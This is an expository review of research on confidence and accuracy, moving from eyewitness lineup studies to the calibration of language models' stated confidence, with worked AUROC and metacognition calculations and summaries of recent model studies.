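Adults who are bad at recognizing faces can also be overconfident. *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that they were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. This is a problem for likelihood-ratio theory because these people may not know they are worse than others at recognizing faces.

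### Estimating accuracy in real cases

In real investigations, researchers have to estimate how accurate witnesses are. Wixted and colleagues (2016) did this using results from 348 robbery lineups in a study with the Houston police. Conditions were often poor, because most of the robberies involved a weapon and most of the witnesses' identifications were of someone of a different race.

Such an estimate can be made with simple arithmetic. Witnesses made 88 highly confident picks, 71 of suspects and 17 of fillers. In a fair lineup of six, witnesses should pick an innocent suspect no more often than any one of the five fillers. Seventeen filler picks average 3.4 per filler position, so at most about 3 of the 71 suspects should have been innocent, which makes the suspect picks at least 95% accurate, ignoring chance variation. The full signal detection model gives about 97% if half of all suspects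 are guilty.

The model also estimates that only 35% of the lineups contained the culprit, and it fits the data significantly worse if that share is set at 50%. It can estimate the share because lineups with a guilty suspect produce a different mix of suspect picks, filler picks and rejections at each confidence level than lineups with an innocent one. If the share is 35%, accuracy would be somewhat lower than 97%.

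To check the method, Wixted and Mickes applied it to the distance experiment without giving the model data on which lineups contained the culprit. The model estimated the share of lineups that did at 45% when it was 50%, and at 60% when it was 61%. When they chose the data so that the true share was 35%, the model estimated 32% for one type of lineup and 37% for the other.

All these estimates assume that the innocent suspects didn't stand out. If witnesses had picked an innocent suspect three times as often as a filler, about 10 of the 71 would have been innocent, and accuracy would have been about 86%. The original researchers gave the witnesses' descriptions to 48 people who hadn't seen the crimes, and those people picked out the suspects no more often than chance. This is good evidence that the photographs were fair, but as critics of the study point out, it can't rule out that a witness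 had already seen the suspect's picture on social media.

Wixted and Mickes therefore fitted a version of the model in which innocent suspects can produce stronger signals than fillers. They found no such bias, and the estimate stayed at 35%. They had first checked that this version could detect bias in 200,000 simulated decisions, but the Houston study had only 348 real ones, so they could have missed a moderate bias.

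Giacona and colleagues divided the same Houston cases by how well the witness had seen the culprit. Highly confident picks were of the suspect rather than a filler 87% of the time after a good view and 71% of the time after a poor one. Giacona and colleagues concluded that poor conditions do make confident witnesses less accurate.

Wixted and Mickes reply that courts care whether an identified suspect is guilty, not how often witnesses pick fillers. They found a similar drop in the distance experiment, from 88% at the two shortest distances to 73% at 110 and 160 feet. But suspect identifications were 98% accurate at the shorter distances and 96% accurate at the longer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

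This is a good answer for a court, but it doesn't apply to language models, which have no fillers to make errors harmless. A model's confident claims should be compared with all of the witnesses' highly confident picks. The accuracy of those picks fell steeply with distance, and at 210 feet nearly half of them were of fillers.

### What happened before the first test

Wixted and Wells also base their argument on the cases of people whom DNA tests later cleared. They write that witnesses had at first identified most of these people with low confidence. Berkowitz and colleagues, including the legal scholar who collected the cases, say the records don't support this.

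In 34 (21%) of 161 trials that ended in wrongful convictions after a mistaken identification, a witness testified to having been unsure at first. In 64 (40%), a witness had originally picked someone else or nobody. Recordings of the entire identification procedure exist for only four cases, so in most cases nobody knows how confident the witness was at first. Without those records, we also can't tell from these cases how often a highly confident first identification was wrong.

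Berkowitz and colleagues say Wixted and others hold the view that "confidence trumps all", and quote Wixted's testimony at a 2019 trial that initial confidence is the most important factor. The researchers they criticized replied that they had never held this view, and that the jurors in the exoneration cases had made that mistake. Wixted and Mickes now recommend considering how quickly the witness decided and the reasons they gave, as well as their confidence.

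The more serious objection is that a witness's memory may change before the first lineup. Berkowitz and colleagues imagine a store clerk who is punched by a customer and later sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a similar attack. The clerk decides that the arrested man is the customer and confidently identifies him in a lineup. Police could run that lineup perfectly and the clerk could still be confidently wrong. Of 703 exonerations in a national registry that involved mistaken witnesses, 321 began when a witness led police to the wrong person from memory, for example by giving a description or seeing the person by chance.

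A suggestive test can also produce confident errors. In one experiment with live showups, the suspect stood beside a police officer as if handcuffed, and half of the false identifications were highly confident, compared with 27% in laboratory showups. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (Mickes, Amendola and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures, but confidence was still informative in its own studies of live showups, which covered 229 people at a science festival and 153 police cases. In the police cases, the strength of the other evidence had to stand in for knowing who was guilty.

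### Harder questions for language models

A language model answering hard questions has a harder task than a witness who had a poor view. A poor view makes the culprit harder to recognize but doesn't change how many lineups contain the culprit. A model gives fewer correct answers when questions are harder, and its correct answers may also be harder to tell from its wrong ones.

When System A's share of correct answers fell to 40%, it gave 99% confidence to 21% of its answers, down from 32%, but those answers still became less accurate. To keep them 93.8% accurate while still giving 99% confidence to the same correct answers, it would have to give that confidence to only 1.8% of its wrong answers instead of 8%.

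People tend to adjust their confidence too little for difficulty, so they are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect*. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, based on a preregistered analysis plan. The models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

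Those question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also created a test in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability. For being within 20 years, the model's average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. For being within one year, its average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%.

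The models differed greatly in how well they adjusted their confidence as difficulty rose. The last column of the table shows how much a model's overconfidence rises for each point of added difficulty. A value of 0 means confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a value of 1 means confidence doesn't fall at all.

| Model | Average confidence | Average probability of being right | Rise in overconfidence |
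|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 |

The five models sold as reasoning models averaged 0.168, and the six ordinary chat models averaged 0.732. All the models in the table guessed almost equally well, so better knowledge of life expectancy can't explain the difference.

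The difficulty is easy to see in this test, because a guess is obviously less likely to be within one year of the right answer than within twenty. But a question about an obscure fact may look just like one about a famous fact. The reasoning models' good results therefore don't show that these models would lower their confidence when a question's wording gives no sign that it is hard.

Average confidence also can't fully answer the question that researchers asked about witnesses, which is whether high confidence becomes rarer in poor conditions or only less accurate. To answer it, a study of models would have to report the share of answers given at the top confidence level and the accuracy of those answers, separately for easy and hard questions. Earlier results suggest that in some models high confidence stays common on hard questions but becomes much less accurate. This happened in the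 small models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested on hard exam questions, as it did with the youngest children in the virtual-reality experiment.

### A sentence that shouldn't matter

Conditions can also get worse without the question becoming obviously harder. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both to 2,364 questions from US medical exams. The sentence was not supposed to affect the diagnosis. They tested nine models, drew ten replies to each question, and used agreement among the replies as the confidence score.

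The largest effects came from saying that the patient identified as homosexual. The table shows the changes, in percentage points for accuracy and confidence.

| Model | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −7.2 | −5.5 | 0.901 / 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −2.9 | −2.6 | 0.860 / 0.838 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −3.1 | −0.1 | 0.725 / 0.716 |
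| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −1.4 | −1.3 | 0.801 / 0.803 |

Part of the effect may come from adding any sentence. Saying that the patient identified as heterosexual lowered OpenBioLLM's accuracy by 2.7 points, much less than the 7.2-point drop. GPT-4.1-mini is the most worrying case for someone relying on confidence, because it made more mistakes but its confidence barely changed. The other three models' confidence fell by nearly as much as their accuracy.

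Testoni and Calixto describe the results as a "calibration crisis", mainly because the Brier scores got worse, by 32% for OpenBioLLM. But OpenBioLLM's drop in accuracy alone raises the uncertainty part of the score from 0.175 to 0.209, about as much as its whole Brier score rose. The smaller changes in AUROC suggest confidence could still separate most right answers from wrong ones.

Trusting high confidence can still be dangerous in individual cases. On questions without answer options, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed one patient's kidney failure to liver disease. When the added sentence was included, it attributed the failure to HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and its confidence stayed high.

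### First answers and later ones

Confidence can also change during a conversation. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six open models on pairs of words. In some pairs the user supplied the second word, and in others the model generated it. The model then had to say where the second word had come from and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

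When the question came right after each pair, the models were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. In a second experiment, the models went through all the pairs before the questions began. Their average confidence in right and wrong answers then differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale.

In some of these conversations, the model received feedback after each reply on whether it was right. Average confidence was then slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. With ten pairs to remember, Llama 3.3 70B became better at identifying where the words had come from (*d′* rose from 2.01 to 2.28). But the AUROC of its confidence was only 0.34, so a wrong answer usually had higher confidence than a right one.

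That figure was low largely because it combined words from the user with words Llama had made up. Llama's confidence differed between the two kinds in a way that didn't match its accuracy on each. For the user's words alone, its confidence was more informative with feedback than without. The experiment tested memory for where a word came from, so its results may not apply to confidence in factual answers.

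Even so, the results are a reason to treat a model's first answer separately from later ones, as eyewitness researchers do with a witness's first lineup. A user who replies "Are you sure?" or "That's right" gives the model information about what the user wants to hear, as the police did with Jennifer Thompson. Unlike the messages in the experiment, which were always true, a user's objection may be wrong. Ranjan and colleagues relate their results to a finding by Kumaran and colleagues that models tend to favor their own earlier answers but react too strongly to contradiction. If so, confidence after an objection could be too high or too low, and a test of first answers wouldn't show which.

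A user can ask a model the same question in a new conversation, without the earlier replies, whereas police can't restore a witness's memory to what it was before the first lineup. Starting a new conversation removes the effect of the user's objections, but not of anything misleading in the question itself. In the medical study, the added sentence came before the model's first answer, just as the store clerk saw the newspaper photograph before the lineup.

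## Comparing models that differ in accuracy

Two models that answer the same questions make different errors, so each model's AUROC measures how well its confidence separates a different set of errors from its correct answers. A more accurate model can therefore have a lower AUROC even if its confidence is no less useful.

Suppose a new version of System A corrects the 90 errors that the old version made at 50% confidence and gives those answers 99% confidence. Everything else stays the same. The new version gets 840 answers right instead of 750, but its AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.68 because the 160 remaining errors all have a confidence of 70% or more. If it had instead corrected the 20 errors at 99% confidence, without changing any confidence scores, its AUROC would have risen to 0.81.

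There is some evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to detect. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check solutions to difficult mathematics problems, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge solutions written by all three. Each model identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest, more easily than errors by the other two. The evidence is indirect because the models judged finished solutions rather than stating confidence in their own answers.

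Easier questions can raise the AUROC. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.891 on medical questions with 80.8% accuracy and 0.781 on a set with 72.2% accuracy. On the hardest set, with 14.8% accuracy, confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A more accurate model didn't necessarily separate them better on that set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 41.0% of the questions right, nearly three times as many as Qwen2.5-32B, but its AUROC was 0.408, meaning its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones.

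Accuracy is a poor guide to AUROC, since a more accurate model can have a higher or lower AUROC. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano but had a lower AUROC (0.786 compared with 0.873). But Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC of the 33 models that Cacioli tested on exam questions and tied for the highest accuracy.

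### Making the comparison fairer

One precaution is to give both models the same questions and compare them question by question. Cacioli did this for several pairs of older and newer models. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Cacioli then looked at the questions each older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70 out of 100.

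Gemma 4 correctly answered 82.6% of the questions that Gemma 3 had got wrong with high confidence, so its AUROC rose mainly because it corrected most of those errors. Its average confidence was still 90.8 on questions that it got wrong and Gemma 3 had got right. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35.0% of its predecessor's confident errors, but its confidence in the errors it repeated fell from 89.1 to 81.2. Cacioli interprets this as a real improvement in the model's ability to judge its own answers. However, confidence fell by about as much on the questions it corrected, from 85.7 to 77.9, so Opus 4.5 may have become more cautious about hard questions without getting better at telling which of its answers were wrong.

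Two models can answer the same questions and get different ones wrong. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7 both answered 1,499 questions, but there were only 49 that both models got wrong. An AUROC based on those 49 errors would have a wide margin of error, and it would leave out every error that only one of the models made.

Another option is to compare only models with similar accuracy. *System Switch* does this for five models that answered 54% to 60% of questions about commands correctly. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, so accuracy can't explain much of the difference. The study doesn't compare AUROCs across the Kev family of models, whose accuracy ranged from 29% to 60%. Restricting comparisons this way is sound, but it excludes comparisons between weak and strong models, which many buyers want to make.

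Researchers can also match the difficulty of the questions. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tests a method that estimates confidence from a model's past attempts. Its AUROC was 0.08 higher than stated confidence's overall, but only 0.05 higher when comparing pairs of questions with the same difficulty score. Part of the original advantage therefore came from recognizing hard questions. This matching requires a difficulty score for every question and discards pairs whose scores differ.

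Calculating AUROC separately for each topic avoids mixing subjects, but it requires many errors in each topic. Across Cacioli's 33 models, the average AUROC was 0.750 for applied subjects such as law and medicine, 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning. The applied questions also had the lowest average accuracy, so their higher AUROC can't be explained simply by easier questions. The topic patterns for individual models were unreliable. When Cacioli randomly split each model's questions in half, the median correlation between the patterns in the two halves was only 0.16.

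### When confidence only reflects the topic

Combining topics can make confidence look better at finding errors than it is within any one topic. Suppose a model answers 100 questions on an easy topic, gets 90 right, and always states a confidence of 0.9. On a hard topic, it gets 30 of 100 right and always states 0.3. The model is perfectly calibrated, but within each topic its correct and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

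Together, the topics have 120 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy topic | Hard topic | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Easy topic | Easy topic | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 |
| Hard topic | Hard topic | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 1,050 |
| Hard topic | Easy topic | 30 × 10 = 300 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **9,600** | **7,800** |

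The pooled AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or 0.81, even though the confidence score only identifies the topic. Suppose the model improves until it also gets 90 questions right on the hard topic, and states 0.9 every time. It has 60 more correct answers and is still perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC falls to 0.5 because the topics no longer differ in difficulty.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates the two sources of a pooled AUROC:

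pooled AUROC = *λ* × AUROC within groups + (1 − *λ*) × AUROC between groups,

where *λ* is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the example, *λ* is 3,000/9,600, or 0.31, and the AUROC between topics is 6,300/6,600, or 0.95. Bulut applies the formula to repeated attempts at the same problem, so each problem is a group. If a model answers every question only once, *λ* is zero. The AUROC then can't show whether confidence picks out bad attempts or only hard questions.

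The difference can be large. Bulut rebuilt a published method that uses the first few words of a model's reasoning to predict whether its answer will be right. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied AI agents that had tried the same tasks several times. A predictor that scored each attempt only by how often agents failed the task had an AUROC of 0.945 on one collection of programming tasks. Pooling can also reverse the ranking of two methods, according to *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026).

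Knowing which questions are difficult still helps in deciding where to spend effort. In the two-topic example, someone with time to check 100 answers would find 70 errors by checking the hard topic, compared with about 40 by checking at random. A company could also send the hard questions to a stronger model. But the score doesn't help someone who asks about only one topic or who has to choose among several answers to the same question.

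Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested both uses with scores based on token probabilities. In all five models, the scores were better at identifying which questions a model tended to get right than at finding the right answers to a single question. The comparison somewhat favors the first use, because averaging the scores for many answers to a question removes some of the noise. Zhou and colleagues still made use of the difference. They used scores from the start of the replies to decide how many answers to generate for each question, and scores from near the end to weight the answers in a vote. This took 82.4% fewer tokens than generating 256 answers to every question, and accuracy rose from 78.71% to 79.54%.

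In simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, stopping a single attempt early increased the number of tasks solved within a fixed budget only when the AUROC for attempts at the same task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The methods they tested had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55 early in an attempt.

### Comparing confidence with an ideal observer

Psychologists try to correct for accuracy by asking how informative a person's confidence could be, given how well the person does the task. Their main method needs a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The quantity *d′* measures the quality of the answers, not of the confidence. It is calculated from the hit rate, which is the share of positive sentences called positive, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of negative sentences called positive.

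The method again assumes that the signals from positive and negative sentences form two bell curves with the same spread. An ideal observer answers "positive" if the signal is above the midpoint between the curves, and its confidence increases with the signal's distance from that midpoint. When the curves overlap a lot, even this observer makes many errors that look like correct answers. The table gives the results for equal numbers of positive and negative sentences.

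| *d′* | Accuracy | AUROC of the ideal observer's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

*Meta-d′* is the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence scores. Suppose two models both have an AUROC of 0.66, but the first is right 69% of the time and the second 84%. Both have a meta-*d′* of about 1. The ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′*, called the *M-ratio*, is 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. The first model's confidence is as informative as its accuracy allows, while the second's could be much more informative.

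In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) used three large datasets to test how well this correction works for people. From the hardest to the easiest conditions, participants' AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, while their M-ratio fell by 0.18 standard deviations. The M-ratio therefore depends much less on difficulty than AUROC does, but it overcorrects slightly.

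The M-ratio also assumes that the answer and the confidence come from the same signal. If a model gets more information after choosing its answer, the ratio can exceed 1. Rahnev warns that mixing easy and hard conditions can distort the results, so the M-ratio doesn't solve the pooling problem.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" was missing. They did 10,000 or 20,000 trials per task and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence could have been more informative.

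Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with *d′*. GPT-5's AUROC differed between tasks, but there was no clear difference in its M-ratio. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when judging positive and negative sentences than Mistral had when judging speech and writing, but DeepSeek's M-ratio was lower. This means DeepSeek's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, but was further from the best possible result for its level of accuracy.

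### Why the method fails for open-ended answers

A question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't have two possible answers, so there is no *d′* to use in the ratio meta-*d′*/*d′*. One workaround is to treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories and confidence as the response, but then *d′* and meta-*d′* come from the same table of confidence and correctness. Cacioli used this approach in an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but now rejects it because it forces the ratio close to 1. Any differences between models mostly reflect the slopes of their ROC curves.

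For example, System A's *d′* is 0.96 at the 70% threshold and 1.15 at the 99% threshold. Using the first as *d′* and the second as meta-*d′* would give a ratio of 1.2. That ratio would only compare two points on one ROC curve, so it wouldn't show that the system's confidence was better than an ideal observer's, even though it is above 1.

Dai and Wang report M-ratios of 0.62 to 0.92 on multiple-choice and mathematics questions. They calculate both parts of the ratio from confidence thresholds, so their results are not comparable with those of Servajean and Servajean, even though both are called M-ratios.

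Meta-*d′* suits tasks where a model chooses between two fixed answers, such as judging whether a given claim is true or false. Servajean and Servajean recommend it for these tasks but acknowledge that its assumptions may not hold for open-ended questions. The standard method also doesn't fit questions with four options.

### Metacognitive information

For open-ended answers, Cacioli uses a measure from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, that needs only confidence scores and grades. *Metacognitive information* is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that disappears once we know its confidence:

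metacognitive information = *I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness).

The entropy *H* measures the uncertainty in bits. If a share *p* of the answers is correct, then

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The mutual information *I* is the entropy *H* of whether an answer is correct, minus the average entropy that remains once the confidence is known. System A answers 75% of questions correctly, so *H* is 0.811 bits. The entropy is 0.337 bits for answers at 99% confidence, 0.709 at 90%, 0.959 at 70% and 0.989 at 50%. The average of these, weighted by the number of answers at each level, is 0.687 bits. The metacognitive information is *I*/*H* = (0.811 − 0.687)/0.811 = 0.153, so knowing the confidence removes about 15% of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct.

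Dividing by the entropy doesn't fully correct for difficulty. In Dayan's two-answer task, an ideal observer's metacognitive information is about 0.06 when *d′* is 1 and about 0.19 when *d′* is 2. The measure also changes with the base rate. If System A's share of correct answers falls to 40% while its ROC curve stays the same, the value rises from 0.153 to 0.166. The value tends to rise with the number of confidence levels too, so comparisons between models should use the same number of levels.

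Cacioli applied the measure to four small models, using eight bins and the average log-probability of each answer's tokens. Each model answered 8,000 questions at each of seven settings, for a total of 224,000 answers. The table gives the results at one setting after Cacioli corrected the grading program. The last two columns are for topics within the trivia questions.

| Model | Accuracy, trivia | Metacognitive information, trivia | Natural Questions | Science and technology | Popular culture |
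|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 | 0.256 | 0.331 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 | 0.140 | 0.345 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 | 0.148 | 0.303 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 | 0.079 | 0.275 |

The highest value on the trivia questions is almost twice the lowest, and their 95% intervals are far apart. But the models rank in a different order on Natural Questions, so the trivia results don't establish a general ranking. Metacognitive information requires extra calculation, but it ranked the models in the same order as AUROC on both sets.

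For every model, confidence removed a smaller share of the uncertainty about answers on science and technology than on any of the other five topics. For Gemma-2, it removed 28% on popular culture but only 8% on science and technology. The overall result would therefore mislead someone who used Gemma-2 mainly for science questions. Differences in difficulty between the topics may explain some of the gap.

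Cacioli also measured how much accuracy improved when each model kept only the more confident half of its trivia answers. Accuracy rose by 26 points for Llama-3-8B-Base, 24 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 17 for Gemma-2. Ranking all four models by gain gave the same order as ranking them by metacognitive information. But a model that starts with higher accuracy has less room to improve. Llama-3-8B-Instruct achieved 59% of its largest possible gain, slightly more than the 55% for Llama-3-8B-Base.

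The seven settings differed in *sampling temperature*, which controls how often a model chooses less probable words and is separate from the temperature used for recalibration. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced accuracy for all four models, but metacognitive information varied by no more than 0.027 for three of them. For Llama-3-8B-Base it varied by 0.103, and confidence became more informative as accuracy fell. A higher AUROC or metacognitive information at a higher temperature is therefore not a reason to use that setting, because the model may be making more errors that are easy to detect.

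## Checking what a confidence score responds to, and whether training improves it

A confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones in a test because it tracks something that usually accompanies being right. In the example with an easy and a hard topic, the score only distinguished the topics. Stated confidence might also reflect whether the model will keep its answer when challenged, whether it would give the same answer again, or how probable the answer's wording is (its fluency), and each possibility needs a different test.

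| What confidence may follow | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Record confidence, then ask the model separately whether to give or withhold each answer | Confidence predicts this decision much better than it predicts correctness |
| Consistency | Draw many answers to each question and find the errors the model nearly always repeats | Confidence is as high for these errors as for repeated correct answers |
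| Fluency | Compare stated confidence with the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities explain most of the variation in confidence |
| Familiarity of the topic | Compare answers within one topic and at one level of difficulty, or teach the model invented facts | Confidence no longer separates right from wrong |

### Commitment to an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested the first possibility in two steps. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose to commit, which would show the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain, which would replace it with "I don't know". The first step didn't mention abstaining.

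Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each confidence score. The first was the usual AUROC for correctness. The second was the chance that a random answer the model committed to had higher confidence than a random answer it withheld. The *decision–truth gap* is the second AUROC minus the first.

Four models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning, giving eight combinations of model and question set. The median gap for the 0-to-100 scale excludes one combination in which nearly every score was 100.

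| Confidence score | AUROC for correctness | Median decision–truth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, with ten labeled levels | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Stated, from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.02 |

A higher AUROC for commitment than for correctness doesn't by itself show that confidence follows commitment. If System A withheld every answer below 90% confidence, its confidence would predict which answers it withheld with an AUROC of 1, compared with 0.758 for correctness. That gap of 0.24 would appear even if the scores were just an imperfect estimate of correctness.

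Kumaran therefore fitted a straight line to predict each answer's stated confidence from its token probability, which was the better guide to correctness. Kumaran then looked at the *residuals*, meaning stated confidence minus predicted confidence. If the line predicts 80% and the stated confidence is 95%, the residual is 15 points.

For the labeled scale, the residuals still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but their median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. Kumaran also reversed the procedure, removing from token probability whatever stated confidence explained. The remainder had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. So once the token probability was known, higher stated confidence suggested that the model would stand by its answer but gave no further evidence that the answer was right.

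Four reasoning models showed a similar gap, which was positive in 15 of 16 combinations and had a median of 0.16. The residuals are harder to interpret for these models because the probability of the final answer's token predicts correctness poorly after a long chain of reasoning. Stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two. The study therefore doesn't rule out that a reasoning model's stated confidence adds information about correctness.

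The residuals show that something unrelated to correctness affects both the stated confidence and the later decision. Random noise in one confidence report wouldn't carry over to the second prompt, so it wouldn't have this effect. The shared cause may be a readiness to commit, or it may be a repeated error of judgment. A model that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will probably do so again when it sees the answer a second time, so it will state high confidence and then commit. Either explanation is a reason not to treat stated confidence as a direct measure of correctness.

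### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model computes its confidence only when asked for it or has already done so by the time it finishes its answer. They studied *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally at each token, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions.

The activations at the line break just after the answer carried information about confidence before the model reached the request for a rating. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced those activations in a high-confidence case with ones from a low-confidence case, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were the same. Activations from another high-confidence case had no such effect. Preventing the model from attending to the question and answer when it stated its confidence also made little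 difference. The model apparently evaluates its answer right after writing it and uses that evaluation later, though they don't claim that this is the only way the model arrives at its stated confidence.

They also tested whether stated confidence merely reflects fluency. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Fluency therefore accounts for little of the variation in this model's stated confidence. But the rest isn't necessarily information about correctness. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens had a slightly higher AUROC than stated confidence (0.75 versus 0.71).

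In the study of commitment, Kumaran used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from the activations, at the same position in Gemma 4 31B. A probe for the later decision to commit or abstain had an AUROC of 0.94, and one for correctness had 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. A familiar topic should be recognizable from the question alone, so the decision probe's lower AUROC there is evidence against familiarity as the main explanation for the decision signal.

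### Errors that a model makes every time

Agreement among repeated answers measures how strongly a model favors one answer. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can calculate this directly from the probabilities of the options:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities and *M* is the number of options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88. The result is the same whether the favored option is right or wrong, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. Drawing more answers gives a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats itself, but no information about whether the repeated answer is true.

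Such errors are common enough to matter. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* sampled three extra answers to each trivia question from each of two models. All three supported the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that repeated errors are at least as frequent in larger models. Four kinds of error detection worked poorly on them, including some that don't rely on agreement between answers. A probe that also used a second model did better, plausibly because the second model doesn't share all of the first one's mistakes.

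*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 replies. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. In some cases, a higher answer log-probability went with correct answers when reasoning was off but with errors when it was on. A confidence score tested in one mode therefore needs to be tested again in the other.

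### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Training might teach a model to recognize its repeated errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer tested this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), using ten small models with publicly available weights. They trained each model to predict, before answering, the probability it would give to the correct option. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

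Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the test topics was 0.73. Part of that difference may be due to the researchers reading the trained predictions from the activations instead of asking the models for a percentage.

The trained confidence tracked accuracy more closely than consistency on arithmetic, but the reverse was true on medical questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence on arithmetic had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. When the model reliably chose the same wrong option on a medical question, its confidence was often far too high. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of blind guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

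Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test resembled the training data. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, and the models had trained on easy additions and harder multiplications. The medical test covered eye diseases, skin diseases and physiology, which were absent from training. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medicine or academic subjects, their confidence also followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence tended to be closer to accuracy when a question resembled the training questions, and closer to consistency when it did not.

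Confidence began to follow consistency early in training, and began to follow the models' accuracy on individual training questions only later. In medicine and academic subjects, this later improvement didn't carry over to new topics. One explanation is that a model can detect how strongly it favors an answer to any question, but has to learn from graded examples which subjects it gets wrong.

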